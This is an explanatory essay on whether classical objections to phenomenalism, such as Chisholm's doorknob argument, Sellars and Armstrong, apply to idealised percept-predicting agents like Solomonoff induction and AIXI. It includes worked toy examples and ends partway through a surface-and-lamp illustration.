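# Do the classical objections to phenomenalism apply to AI agents that predict their percepts?

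## Phenomenalism and agents that predict their percepts

Phenomenalism is the view that physical things, or statements about them, reduce to actual and possible experiences. On this view, tables exist, but a table is nothing more than the experiences people have, or would have, when they approach it, such as its brown look and hard feel. The view grew out of the empiricism of David Hume and John Stuart Mill, and by the middle of the twentieth century it was one of the standard positions on perception. Most philosophers then gave it up in response to a series of objections made from the 1940s to the 1960s.

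The theory of artificial intelligence has since produced something that resembles phenomenalism. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that uses only a stream of data. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter later based an ideal agent, AIXI, on it. AIXI's inputs are numbers, such as coded camera frames, rather than objects such as tables. Each of its hypotheses is a program that outputs more numbers of the same kind. This raises the question of whether the classical objections to phenomenalism, if sound, also apply to AIXI.

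### From Mill to the translators

Phenomenalism took shape from attempts to deal with gaps in perception. Many empiricists held that a person who looks at a coin from an angle is directly aware of a sense-datum, a private item that really is silver and elliptical, and not of the coin. If the coin is just a collection of such items, it stops existing whenever everybody leaves the room. According to the encyclopedia article *Phenomenalism*, George Berkeley made God the continuing basis of objects, while Hume's official view was that people fill the gaps in imagination and wrongly suppose that something lasted through them. Bertrand Russell for a time believed in sense-data that nobody senses. In 1865, Mill proposed what became the classic solution, that matter consists of "permanent possibilities of sensation".

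When phenomenalists call an object a "permanent possibility" of sensation, they mean that people would in fact have the sensations under conditions that one can specify, not just that the sensations involve no contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* gives the example of a large brown table in a certain room. To believe in the table is to believe that someone has had, is having or will have table-like sense-data along with sense-data of that room, or that someone would have them if they had the sense-data of going there. The possibility need not last forever, since tables can be destroyed.

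Mill's phenomenalism was a claim about what matter is, but his twentieth-century successors turned it into a claim about language. They held that every statement about a physical thing means the same as some set of statements about experience. This report calls that view translational phenomenalism, and most of the famous objections attack it. On this view, "I see a book on the table" means that I have sense-data of a red, rectangular, solid-seeming shape on a flat brown expanse. "There is a book in the next room" means that if you were in that room, you would have such sense-data. Unlike Mill, these philosophers don't have to explain how a table could be made partly of mere possibilities, because the conditional expresses the possibility.

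Phenomenalism appealed to philosophers largely because of an argument that comes from Hume. People learn that one thing causes another only by experiencing the two together. Nobody can experience something that lies outside all experience, so nobody could ever learn that a hidden table causes the brown look. Yet people do know that there are tables. The phenomenalist infers that statements about tables must be about experience. Phenomenalism was also economical, since it posits one kind of thing instead of two. And it suited the logical positivists, who took the meaning of a statement to lie in how one verifies it, and who hoped to treat talk of electrons as a summary of what physicists observe.

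Phenomenalists never fully translated statements about physical objects into statements about sense data. They usually gave only one or two of the sense-datum conditionals that a full translation would need, and in 1957 Roderick Chisholm argued that no such conditional is even part of what a physical statement means.

### Prediction from data alone

In the version of Solomonoff's problem that Sterkenburg (2026) adopts in *Solomonoff Induction*, a predictor sees a growing string of 0s and 1s and must give, at each point, a probability for the next bit. The problem does not mention physical objects such as tables. It is broader than it looks, because any recording can be encoded as a string of bits. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a teaching dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a robot with a webcam that has 1920 by 1080 pixels, uses 32 bits per pixel, and refreshes 60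 times a second. Each frame is a number about 66 million bits long. Such a frame is a percept, meaning one item of sensory input to an agent.

The predictor's hypotheses are all the programs that print strings of bits on a fixed universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. No valid program may be the beginning of another, so that the weights add up to no more than 1. Without that rule, the programs "0", "1" and "01" would already have a total weight of 1.25.

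Write ℓ(p) for the length of program p, and let M(x) be the total weight of all programs whose output begins with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every p whose output begins with x.

The probability that the next bit is 1, after the data x, is then M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)). In other words, the predictor discards every program that has got a bit wrong and combines the remaining programs' predictions of the next bit using their original weights.

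A toy case with four programs shows the whole procedure. The program lengths are invented, and the weights are in units of 1/512 so that they are whole numbers.

| Program | Length | Output | Weight at the start | After 01 | After 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: print 0 for ever | 4 bits | 000000… | 32 | out | out |
| B: repeat 01 | 5 bits | 010101… | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| C: repeat 0110 | 7 bits | 011001… | 4 | 4 | out |
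| D: print 0101, then 1 for ever | 9 bits | 010111… | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four programs output 0 first, so a first bit of 0 changes nothing. For the second bit, A predicts 0 and the other three predict 1, which gives 1 a probability of 21/53, or about 40%. If the second bit is 1, A is eliminated, although it had the most weight. B and D then predict 0 for the third bit and C predicts 1, so the probability of 0 is 17/21, or about 81%. The third bit is 0, which eliminates C. B and D both correctly predict 1 for the fourth bit, so their relative weights don't change. They differ on the fifth, where B's prediction of 0 has a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. B's weight never rose, and it leads now because A and C were eliminated.

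The real method runs over infinitely many programs. Some of them copy B for a million bits and then do something else, so the predictor can become very confident but never certain. In another version, which is preferred in Arbital's dialogue, programs give probabilities instead of printing definite bits. The predictor then multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to the observed data. If three hypotheses start at odds of 3:2:1 and gave the data probabilities of 1/6, 1/4 and 1/2, they end up with equal weights. Throwing a program out is the special case in which it gave the data a probability of zero.

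We can add a fifth program, E, to the table. E is 12 bits long and simulates a lamp on a timer. It computes when the lamp is on and how hot the bulb is, and it prints 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark. Its output is 010101…, the same as B's, so no data could distinguish the two programs. B will outweigh E by 128 to 1 as long as both match the data, purely because B is 7 bits shorter. The bulb's temperature is an example of latent state, which is anything a program computes on the way to its output but never prints.

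An agent doesn't need latent state to predict its percepts in the toy case, but it probably does to predict a webcam's frames. As one of the speakers in Arbital's dialogue points out, the laws of physics take far less code to write down than a day of video, so a short program for predicting the frames may well compute a physical world and then print what the camera would pick up. Much of what such a program computes would never appear in its output. One of the main disputes is whether any of that content amounts to a claim about an unseen world.

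The method's guarantee concerns only the output. Sterkenburg measures a predictor's loss by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each bit that came up, and proves that a weighted mixture's total loss never exceeds that of any one of its members by more than a fixed amount. With Solomonoff's weights, that amount is at most the member's length in bits. The predictor's total loss can therefore exceed program B's by at most 5 bits, however long the string gets. The theorem doesn't show whether B or E better explains where the string came from.

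One weakness of Solomonoff induction is that no computer can carry it out, so it remains an ideal. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a string by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this string, but the predictor never learns it. A predictor that learns every computable string, as Solomonoff induction does, therefore cannot itself be computable.

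The other weakness is that program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. The enthusiast in Arbital's dialogue thinks this matters little. Suppose a machine gives a 1-bit code to the rule "the next bit is 1 with 99% probability", and a 200-bit code to a rule that learns the frequency as it goes. On data that is half 0s and half 1s, the learning rule overtakes the other within about a hundred bits. Sterkenburg is more concerned, because the probabilities that two machines give to any particular string can differ by any factor. The enthusiast has a point about long-run prediction, but data never bears on B against E, so the verdict between them depends entirely on the choice of machine.

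### AIXI adds actions and rewards

Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, Hutter's AIXI also acts, in a repeating cycle that he describes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). In each cycle, the agent takes an action, such as moving a robot arm, and the environment returns an observation, "e.g. a camera image", and a numerical reward. In the notation of *Quantum AIXI* (2025), the observation and the reward together make up the percept, so the reward is part of the agent's input, just as a camera image is.

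A hypothesis here is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) illustrates such a program by treating the environment as a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, with several tapes. The agent's actions arrive on an input tape, and the machine writes observations and rewards on an output tape. It also has working tapes, on which it can move back and forth freely. The agent reads only the output tape, so it does not see the latent state, which is what is on the working tapes.

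AIXI weights these programs by length, as before, and throws out those that contradict its past percepts. It then picks the action that leads to the highest expected total reward up to the end of its lifetime, at cycle m:

a_k = arg max Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The maxima are taken over the agent's present and later actions, and the sums between them are taken over the percepts it might receive in response. The last sum is over every program q that would output the whole history of percepts if given the whole history of actions. This last sum is Solomonoff's M with the actions added as input.

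For a single step, the formula is a weighted average. Suppose two programs remain, with weights of 16 and 1. Under the heavier program, pressing a button brings a reward of 1 and waiting brings nothing. Under the lighter one, pressing brings nothing and waiting brings 10. The expected reward is 16/17 (about 0.94) for pressing and 10/17 (about 0.59) for waiting, so AIXI presses. If the reward of 10 were 20 instead, AIXI would wait, even though it assigns the lighter program a probability of only 1/17.

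AIXI, like Solomonoff induction, is incomputable, so it serves as a standard, and nobody proposes to run it as it stands. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called it apparently the first sound and complete theory of a universal optimal rational agent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still uses "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of a scale of machine intelligence. If an agent that thinks only in percepts is flawed, the flaw is in the ideal itself, and more computing power would not fix it.

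### Four claims under one name

Is AIXI a phenomenalist, then? The word covers at least four different claims, and people who accept one of them often reject the next.

The meaning claim is translational phenomenalism, and Solomonoff induction can be read this way. In Arbital's dialogue, the two speakers agree to treat the probability that Canada will invade the United States as the probability, given everything one has seen so far, that one will see a news headline announcing the invasion within the next 300 million seconds. This translates a physical statement into a statement about percepts, though not very well, since a hoax headline would make the second true even if the first were false. But the speakers introduce this translation, and the formula for M doesn't require it.

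A philosopher can drop translation and still hold the existence claim, that physical things are nothing more than actual and possible experiences, as Pelczar (2019) does in *Defending Phenomenalism*. On this account, a gold brick is a potential for experiences as of a gold brick, one that fits in with all the other potentials for experience, and these potentials rest on nothing further. Pelczar denies that facts about experience logically entail facts about physical things. A world could have every potential for experience that ours has and some extra ones, such as the potential to see the vats in which everybody's brain is floating, and that world might contain no trees. The theory requires only that a world with exactly our potentials would have all our physical things. Objections to translation do not obviously apply to this view.

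The existence claim can even be combined with Solomonoff's mathematics. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate Algorithmic Idealism, which one of them defends and the other attacks. The theory's basic items are "self states", which in the simplest version are strings of bits. The chance that a string continues with a 0 or a 1 is its algorithmic probability, which is essentially the ratio that Solomonoff's predictor uses. Solomonoff uses this ratio for prediction, but Algorithmic Idealism treats it as a law of nature that acts directly on the self state, and treats the physical world as a pattern that emerges from it. The defender needs two postulates to reach this view, and a person can build or admire a Solomonoff predictor without accepting either.

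The evidence claim is that all knowledge of physical things ultimately rests on experience. Phenomenalists believe this, but so did John Locke, who thought that external objects cause our experiences and that we may infer the objects as the best explanation of them. Phenomenalists differ from realists like Locke in accepting Hume's premise that no such inference can work.

The design claim is that an agent is built to score its hypotheses only by how well they predict its own percepts, apart from a head start for short programs. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI are the pure cases of such a percept-predicting agent. An agent of this kind satisfies the design claim by construction, but that does not commit it to any of the other three claims. A materialist could write its code, and its leading hypothesis could be a simulation of an entire universe in which percepts are a tiny by-product. The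 design resembles the evidence claim in that only percepts change the agent's confidence, but the evidence claim is about what justifies human beliefs, and no claim about that follows from a scoring rule.

Percepts also differ from the experiences that phenomenalists described. Sense-data were private, mental and directly present to somebody's awareness, and they were supposed to actually have the colours and shapes that people see. A percept is an input number. The number that codes a frame of a brown table is not brown, and the formulas would work the same on a file of share prices. Some machines that receive percepts may also have experiences, but the theory does not depend on this. McQueen and Müller likewise do not require self states to be conscious. A patient under anaesthetic is in one at every moment of the operation. The comparison with phenomenalism therefore holds only if one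 puts "percept" wherever the phenomenalist wrote "experience". After that substitution, objections that depend on the mental character of sense-data may no longer apply. Part of the case for phenomenalism is also lost, because no argument from Hume is needed to show that a computer gets its data through an input port.

On one view, the classical objections to phenomenalism do not apply to an agent based only on the design claim. The best-known objections target the idea that physical statements mean the same as statements about experience, and the agent does not depend on that idea because its programs compute outputs without translating any statements. On another view, the objections return in a new form. A camera's image depends on the camera's position, so a program that simulates a world also needs a bridge rule, which specifies which events in that world are the agent's percepts. Finding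 the right rule may be as hard as any problem phenomenalists faced in translating physical statements into statements about experience. An agent whose rewards are themselves percepts also has no evident way to value something it will never perceive.

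## What the classical objections say and what each assumes

The objection that did most to end phenomenalism comes from Roderick Chisholm's 1948 paper *The Problem of Empiricism*. Chisholm was responding to C. I. Lewis, who had worked out in detail how statements about physical things might get their meaning from experience. Chisholm's argument concerns only whether such statements can be translated into statements about experience. Other philosophers attacked phenomenalism as an account of what exists, and their objections rest on different assumptions.

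### Lewis's conditionals

In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), Lewis analysed physical statements into conditionals of this form: if I had a certain appearance before me and seemed to do a certain thing, then in all probability a certain further appearance would follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* gives some of his examples. "A sheet of paper lies before me" implies that if I seemed to see the sheet and seemed to move my eyes, I would probably seem to see it shift. It also implies that if I seemed to feel the paper and seemed to tear it, I would probably seem to see or feel torn paper. Each conditional needs the word "seem" because it would otherwise be about actual paper, eyes and hands, which are the kind of thing the analysis is supposed to explain.

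Lewis thought that the statement about the paper entails an indefinitely large set of such conditionals, and that the set entails the statement. Since the conditionals concern what would happen, they can all be true of paper in a locked drawer. Lewis relied on this to deny that he was making the paper depend on anybody's mind. He also denied that a table is just the sum of its appearances. Other people called his position "analytic phenomenalism", but he did not. He accepted the meaning claim but did not endorse the existence claim, so an argument can refute Lewis without refuting the existence claim.

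### The doorknob argument

Lewis also held that "There is a doorknob in front of me" entails that if I seemed to see a doorknob and seemed to reach for it, then in all probability I would seem to touch one. *Factual Phenomenalism* (Bolender, 1998) sets out Chisholm's case against this entailment. We can put the case in five steps.

1. If the doorknob statement means the same as a set of statements about experience, it entails every statement in the set, including the conditional about reaching.
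2. Whatever a statement entails, it entails no matter what else is true. "This is a square" entails "This has four sides", and no further fact about the square can change that.
3. There could be a doorknob in front of me while I am paralysed and hallucinate that I am moving my arm.
4. I might then seem to see the doorknob and seem to reach for it, with little chance of seeming to touch it. The doorknob statement would be true and the conditional false.
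5. So the doorknob statement does not entail the conditional.

The paralysis example refutes one conditional, but Chisholm needs to refute them all. He does this by constructing similar counterexamples. If the test is touch, my fingers might be numb. If the claim is that a red book would look red, a strong blue lamp might be shining on it. Chisholm expects that, for any test the phenomenalist proposes, some physical circumstance could spoil it even though the object is there. He generalises from cases rather than proving this, but it is hard to think of a test that no injury, drug or unusual lighting could spoil.

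A phenomenalist might add the missing condition to the statement being translated, so that it reads "There is a doorknob in front of me, and I am neither paralysed nor hallucinating". But as Bolender points out, the phenomenalist then has to translate "I am not paralysed", which raises the same problem. Each repair adds more physical information, and the regress never reaches a physical statement with purely sensory consequences.

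Lewis preferred to expand the appearance in the if-clause to include everything relevant that the person is aware of, such as the look of daylight or a feeling of being clear-headed. This handles people who can tell that they are drunk, but it doesn't handle a hallucination that comes with a feeling of clear-headedness, which Chisholm is free to suppose.

### Lewis's reply

Lewis replied with *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948), in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy*. He mainly objected that Chisholm had misunderstood the words "in all probability".

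To illustrate Lewis's point with invented numbers, suppose that on 1,000 occasions people with a doorknob in front of them seemed to see it and to reach for it. On 990 of these they seemed to touch it, and on the other 10 their fingers were numb and they felt nothing. When a doorknob is there and people seem to see it and to reach for it, the probability that they will seem to touch it is then 99%. If their fingers are also numb, the probability is zero. Both figures are correct, so the numb fingers don't refute the first one. Lewis concluded that the rule in step 2 fails when the entailed statement is a probability statement.

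As it stands, this reply doesn't work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Chisholm could answer that the rule follows from what entailment is. If the doorknob statement entails another statement, it can't be true while the other is false, even if the other is a statement of probability. Lewis also can't use the 99% figure, because it applies to people who have a doorknob in front of them, and his conditional was supposed to say in purely sensory terms what it is for a doorknob to be there. He needs contact to be probable given only the sight and the reaching. Chisholm can then ask again whether that probability claim could be false for someone who has numb fingers and a doorknob in front of them.

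Lewis could put the doorknob back into the condition, but the translation would still fail. If people learn from experience that contact is probable given a doorknob, they must already know about doorknobs, so the conditional can't explain how they know about them. If the connection instead holds because of what "doorknob" means, then it is also a matter of meaning that contact is improbable given a doorknob and numb fingers. Part of the meaning of "doorknob" would then concern fingers, which are physical things.

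Lewis's second reply divides the numb-fingers story into cases. In the ordinary case, people notice the numbness. Someone whose fingers tingle will probably feel no contact, but that is compatible with the more general conditional, which doesn't mention tingling. In another case, the numbness is recent and has no noticeable signs. The person still remembers feeling contact after seeing and reaching for things in the past, and Lewis measured probability against the person's evidence. On that evidence, the person will probably feel contact, even though they won't this time.

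The hardest case is someone who has been numb for years without any sign of it. This person's memories make contact improbable, so the conditional fails. Roderick Firth, another of Lewis's students, suggested a reply in his 1950 paper *Radical Empiricism and Perceptual Relativity*. Someone with that history would never have come to expect contact, and that expectation is part of the thought the rest of us express with "There is a doorknob". The conditional fails for someone who lacks our thought, which is arguably irrelevant to what our thought entails.

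The encyclopedia entry describes this second reply as less clear-cut but perhaps more promising. The reply has a serious problem, though. On Lewis's reading, the conditional is true because of what a person remembers, so it would be just as true for someone with the same memories in front of a perfect hologram of a doorknob. The conditional therefore can't help state the difference between a doorknob and a hologram, and a translation has to state that difference. Adding more conditionals doesn't help if memory settles the truth of each one in the same way. Firth's suggestion has a further problem, because two people in the same room could mean different things by "doorknob" if their histories differ.

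Lewis wrote that if no physical statement has consequences for experience without further premises about the conditions of perception, his type of empiricism is "altogether indefensible" and leads to scepticism. Chisholm and W. V. Quine both accepted that no physical statement has such consequences by itself, but denied that scepticism follows. Chisholm held that my belief that I am seeing a doorknob has some justification simply because it is a spontaneous perceptual belief, much as Lewis had allowed for memories. Quine held that whole sets of physical statements have consequences for experience even though single statements don't, and that we test those sets against experience. If Quine is right, Chisholm's argument depends on translating one statement at a time, and it leaves open whether an entire theory of the world could have consequences for experience.

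### The coloured-light example

The encyclopedia article *Phenomenalism* traces an objection about coloured light to Firth's 1950 paper and calls it perhaps the most devastating objection of all. White wallpaper looks white under white light and red under red light, so someone who sees red can't tell whether the wallpaper or the light is red. A reader disputes the credit in a comment on the article, saying that the objection comes from the appendix to Chisholm's 1957 book *Perceiving* and that Firth defended the empiricism it threatens.

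The objection is very probably Chisholm's. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but other accounts are consistent with it. Bolender uses the example of the red book under the blue lamp when explaining Chisholm's 1948 argument. Firth did discuss perceptual relativity, which is in his paper's title, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him in defense of Lewis.

The book example shows that the physical statement doesn't entail the sensory one, since the physical statement is true and the expected experience is missing. The wallpaper example shows that the entailment also fails in the other direction, since one experience fits two physical situations. Phenomenalists can answer the wallpaper example more easily. Someone could switch off the lamp or carry a strip of the paper to a window, and the two situations would then produce different experiences. To block this reply, a critic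 would have to imagine a red light that follows the wallpaper everywhere and can never be detected. A phenomenalist may then fairly ask how the two situations differ.

### Endless conditionals and the perceiver's body

Another common objection is that the list of conditionals would never end. No list of experiences seems enough to guarantee that a doorknob is real, since the next experience might reveal that it is a fake.

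A. J. Ayer, the leading British translational phenomenalist, argued that a modest run of the right experiences could settle that there was a telephone at a given time, whatever happened later. If his telephone turned into a flowerpot before his eyes, he said, he would not conclude that there had never been a telephone. Bolender replies by imagining a voice out of nowhere that correctly predicts that the earth will open and release baby chicks carrying miniature umbrellas, and that people's heads will turn out to contain hamsters at tiny control panels. The voice then announces that no physical object has ever existed. Bolender argues that someone who had witnessed all this should at least hesitate to say there had been a telephone.

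Bolender concludes that nothing less than the complete set of sensory facts guarantees any physical fact. His inference is questionable because it moves from what a person should doubt to what makes a statement true. Even if it is sound, a phenomenalist can accept infinite sets. People understand "Every number has a successor" without listing the numbers, because they have a rule for continuing the list. The more serious problem is that the phenomenalist has no such rule for the sensory conditionals. The obvious rule is to include those that would hold if there were a telephone in the room, but this uses the physical statement that the conditionals were supposed to translate.

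Wilfrid Sellars, in a 1963 essay also called *Phenomenalism*, argued that physical terms can't be removed. Suppose that whenever I seem to walk through my front door, I then seem to see a blue coat-stand. This regularity is true of my experience and mentions only appearances, but it holds because of how I furnished my hall, and it would mislead anyone who applied it to other doors. To separate the regularities peculiar to my life from those any perceiver would find, I have to describe in physical terms who is perceiving, with what sense organs, where, and in what light. Conditionals that use only sensory terms are therefore too local to give the meaning of "doorknob", and the ones that are general enough presuppose bodies and places.

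Sellars's argument assumes, and Lewis agreed, that physical statements are about a world that different people share. Lewis might have replied that each of us can use imagination and empathy to form an idea of other people's experiences without first describing their bodies. That would answer Sellars's stronger claim, that we can't even understand talk of other people's possible experiences without the physical background. But it would not explain how patterns in one person's experience could support a conclusion about what anybody would experience. Drawing that conclusion requires some beliefs about how the world affects people's senses.

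Sellars also disagreed with Lewis about evidence. Lewis thought that knowledge must rest on an awareness of appearances that can't be mistaken, because "if anything is to be probable, something must be certain". Sellars replied that a state can count as true only within a practice in which people give reasons and correct one another. If he is right, an awareness that can't be corrected could not support a belief. Nelson Goodman argued more mildly that the starting points of knowledge need only some credibility of their own and can be corrected later. His criticism is enough to refute Lewis's demand for certainty, but someone who accepts it can still hold that all knowledge of physical things rests on experience.

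### Causes, coincidences and empty worlds

The remaining objections would matter even if someone produced a perfect translation. Suppose a pipe bursts in an empty attic, and an hour later a woman downstairs sees a stain spread across her ceiling. The burst pipe caused the stain. But according to the phenomenalist, the burst pipe was only a fact about what people would have experienced if they had gone up to the attic. Nobody went up, and it seems that an experience nobody had can't cause a stain.

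A phenomenalist who follows Hume on causation can answer this objection. If causation is just regular succession, then "The burst caused the stain" means that experiences of stains regularly follow the availability of experiences of burst pipes. The objection assumes that a cause must be something actual that produces its effect, and a Humean denies this.

David Armstrong raised the same worry in a form that doesn't depend on any theory of causation. In *Truth and Truthmakers* (2004), he asks what makes the phenomenalist's conditionals true, and credits the idea to C. B. Martin. One such conditional is that if someone opened the safe, they would see jewels. A realist can say this is true because there are jewels in the safe. The phenomenalist can't explain it that way, because on that view the jewels consist in the truth of conditionals like this one. The phenomenalist has to say either that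 nothing makes it true or that more conditionals do. Armstrong considered this a kind of cheating, because it relies on truths that nothing in the world accounts for. His objection assumes that a conditional can't be true without something else making it true.

In *Philosophy and Scientific Realism* (1963), J. J. C. Smart argued that if electrons don't exist, and talk of them is only a device for predicting what we observe, then it is a cosmic coincidence that observable things behave just as if electrons existed. His target was a view about the unobservable things of physics, but the argument also applies to ordinary objects such as tables. J. L. Mackie's *Problems from Locke* (1976) makes a related argument from the gaps in perception. Suppose I light a fire, leave the room and come back to find ash. A fire that kept burning while I was away explains why I saw flames and later ash. Without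 it, I have two disconnected experiences and a rule that such pairs go together.

Smart and Mackie reject Hume's premise that nobody could ever have grounds for inferring things outside all experience. They also assume that a pattern this widespread needs an explanation. Phenomenalists can fairly reply that explanation has to stop somewhere, and that realists don't explain the laws of physics either. But realists stop at a better place, because they leave unexplained only a few laws and some facts about how matter is arranged, while phenomenalists leave unexplained an enormous collection of facts about possible experiences. Nobody has found a manageable way to describe that collection except by describing the physical objects.

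Armstrong also objected, in *Perception and the Physical World* (1961), that a physical world could exist without any minds, as ours did for most of its history. Phenomenalists usually reply that if somebody had been there, they would have had the appropriate experiences. But an observer near the young Earth would have needed a body, air and protection from the heat, so the conditional would describe a different situation from the one that existed. Phenomenalists can avoid this by mentioning only experiences in the if-clause, but then Sellars's objection applies, because it is no longer clear which experiences an observer with no body or location would have.

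Phenomenalism also has difficulty accounting for other minds. If physical things reduce to my experiences alone, other people's bodies do too, and it is unclear how those people could have experiences of their own. If physical things reduce to everybody's experiences, I need to know about other people's minds before I can know about bodies, but their bodies seem to be my only evidence for their minds.

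### Phenomenalism without translation

Bolender thinks Chisholm's objection should not have led philosophers to abandon phenomenalism, and he supports this by comparing phenomenalism with materialism. Materialists once hoped to state, in physical terms, a condition that holds whenever someone is in pain, such as the firing of certain nerve fibres. Hilary Putnam then pointed out that physically very different creatures might also feel pain, so no such condition was likely to exist. Instead of giving up materialism, many materialists retreated to supervenience, the claim that two worlds exactly alike physically would also be exactly alike mentally. Supervenience does not require translating "pain" into statements about nerves.

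Bolender proposes the same retreat for phenomenalists. In his terms, a world's "sensory Book" is the set of all its sensory truths, including truths about what people would experience, and its "physical Book" is the set of all its physical truths. "Factual phenomenalism" is the claim that two worlds with the same sensory Book must have the same physical Book. Chisholm's paralysis example doesn't threaten this claim, because a world in which I am paralysed would have a different sensory Book from one in which I am not. For instance, the two Books would differ about what a doctor who examined me would see.

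Bolender also argues that this view keeps an advantage over realism. A phenomenalist who infers that there are physical objects is inferring further sensory facts from known ones, and people check such inferences every day, as when they expect a sunrise and then look. A realist who holds that we are directly aware only of our own experiences has to infer something that nobody can check in this way. Mark Sainsbury had replied that the two inferences are equally safe, since experience contradicts the realist's only when it also contradicts the phenomenalist's. Bolender answers that the danger is believing in things that don't exist, which a realist could do without ever making a wrong prediction. He is right that the realist takes on an extra risk, but its size depends on whether Smart's kind of argument gives good grounds for believing in the extra things.

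Pelczar also relies on supervenience, since he holds that a world with exactly our potentials for experience would have all our physical things. He holds that conscious experience does not reduce to anything more basic, and he calls the potentials "pure" because nothing underlies them. This rules out supports such as Berkeley's God and Kant's things in themselves. Pelczar's 2023 book, *Phenomenalism: A Metaphysics of Chance and Experience*, develops the same approach.

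Pelczar turns the objection from empty worlds into a point in his favour. A potential for experience can exist without ever being realised, and most of those in our world never are. So there could be a world with all the potentials of ours in which nobody ever has an experience. On his view, that world would contain all of our mountains and apples. Berkeley can't say this, because he takes an apple to be a collection of actual experiences. Pelczar considers it obvious that a world physically like ours could lack consciousness, and he recommends phenomenalism because it allows for this while still reducing the physical to the mental.

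Pelczar's handling of sceptical scenarios shows how hard it is to find a counterexample to the supervenience claim. The treeless world of brains in vats has an extra potential, to see the vats, so it is not a counterexample. A critic can stipulate that a law of nature prevents anyone from ever perceiving the vats. Pelczar replies that the two worlds still differ mentally, because in the vat world, but not in ours, certain experiences would occur if it were not for that law.

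The reply succeeds, but a realist could accept it as well. Realists and phenomenalists can agree that every physical difference would change what someone would experience under some circumstance, however remote. They still disagree about whether the facts about possible experience depend on the physical facts or the other way round. A realist will say that the extra potential exists because of the vats, while Pelczar has to say that the vats consist in potentials of this kind. His position therefore depends on his claim that the potentials are pure, which Armstrong, Smart and Mackie give reasons to doubt. Once phenomenalists give up the claim that statements about physical objects can be translated into statements about experience, Chisholm's argument no longer affects them, and the main objections are the ones about causes and explanation.

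The table lists each objection with the claim it attacks and the assumption it depends on. None of the objections attacks the design claim, because the philosophers in this debate were discussing what physical statements mean, what exists and how people know about it, not how to build a predictor.

| Objection | Claim it attacks | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysis, numb fingers, blue lamp (Chisholm) | Meaning | A translation gives each physical statement its own consequences for experience |
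| Wallpaper under red light | Meaning | Two different physical situations can match in all the relevant experiences |
| The conditionals never end | Meaning | A translation needs a finite list, or a rule for extending it that uses no physical terms |
| The perceiver's body (Sellars) | Meaning | Physical statements are about a world that different perceivers share |
| No infallible starting point (Sellars, Goodman) | Evidence, in Lewis's strong form | Whatever supports a belief must itself be open to correction |
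| Possible experiences can't cause anything | Existence | Causes are actual things that produce their effects |
| Nothing makes the conditionals true (Armstrong) | Existence | A conditional can't be true without something actual behind it |
| Cosmic coincidence and gaps (Smart, Mackie) | Existence, and Hume's premise about inference | Widespread patterns in experience need an explanation |
| Worlds without perceivers (Armstrong) | Existence; also meaning, if the if-clause needs an observer | Physical things could exist without any minds |
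| Other minds | Existence and evidence | Other people have experiences that don't reduce to mine |

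## The argument that prediction programs escape the translation objections

A translation objection attacks the claim that statements about physical things mean the same as statements about experience. A percept-predicting agent has a rule for scoring programs and no theory of meaning, so it is not obvious that such an objection can reach it. The exemption argument concludes that it can't:

1. Translation objections refute the claim that physical statements mean the same as statements about experience, and they refute nothing else.
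2. A percept-predicting agent makes no such claim.
3. The agent's programs may compute any latent state on the way to their output, including a full physics.
4. So translation objections do not touch the agent.

The conclusion follows from the first two premises alone, but so would the trivial conclusion that Chisholm's objection does not apply to a thermostat, which also makes no claims about meaning. The premise about latent state makes the argument interesting. Phenomenalists used translation to get from experience to a world of tables and lamps. If a program can compute the states of tables and lamps while being scored only on its predictions of percepts, an agent may be able to get from experience to that world without translating anything.

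### Where the premises come from

The premises come from separate debates. Bolender's defence of phenomenalism without translation supports the premise about what the objections refute, at least for Chisholm's argument.

The premise that the agent makes no claim about meaning rests on the mathematics. Sterkenburg defines a predictor using only bits and probabilities, so the definition contains no sentences that could have the same meaning. In the LessWrong edition of *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky 2021), the enthusiast concedes that Solomonoff induction doesn't contain the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what they mean, and empirical ones. In the dialogue, this counts against Solomonoff induction as a complete theory of knowledge, but it helps the exemption argument, because a translation is supposed to be an analytic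 truth and the formalism is not committed to any.

The premise about latent state owes most to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay against logical positivism, *No Logical Positivist I*. *This Territory Does Not Exist* (2020), an online essay that sides with the positivists, quotes the main points of Yudkowsky's essay. Yudkowsky argues that people can often describe visible events more briefly by talking about unseen causes, as when they use atoms to summarise many chemical reactions. Those causes need not themselves be described in terms of experience. Describing an electron that way would be very tedious, and the brevity would be lost.

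An exchange under the online post *Solomonoff's solipsism* applies the same idea to programs. The post argues that Solomonoff induction gives zero probability to anything existing beyond the self, since all its hypotheses are one-dimensional sequences of states. A commenter replies that this confuses a model with its predictions. A model might contain the laws of a universe, 13.7 billion years of history, and an observer with a particular sensor that has just been switched on, yet predict only that the first bit is 0 with 90% probability. Such a model needs a lot of code, so its weight is small but not zero.

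### A surface and a lamp

A small example shows how an agent can learn about a surface without a translation. A surface is either white or red, and so is the lamp that lights it. The agent's camera gives the percept "red" unless both are white. The agent can switch the lamp between white and red. The four programs that simulate the four possible starting states are equally long, so they start with equal weights.

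| Surface | Lamp at the start | First percept | Percept after toggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | white | white | red |
| white | red | red | white |
| red | white | red | red |
| red | red | red | red |

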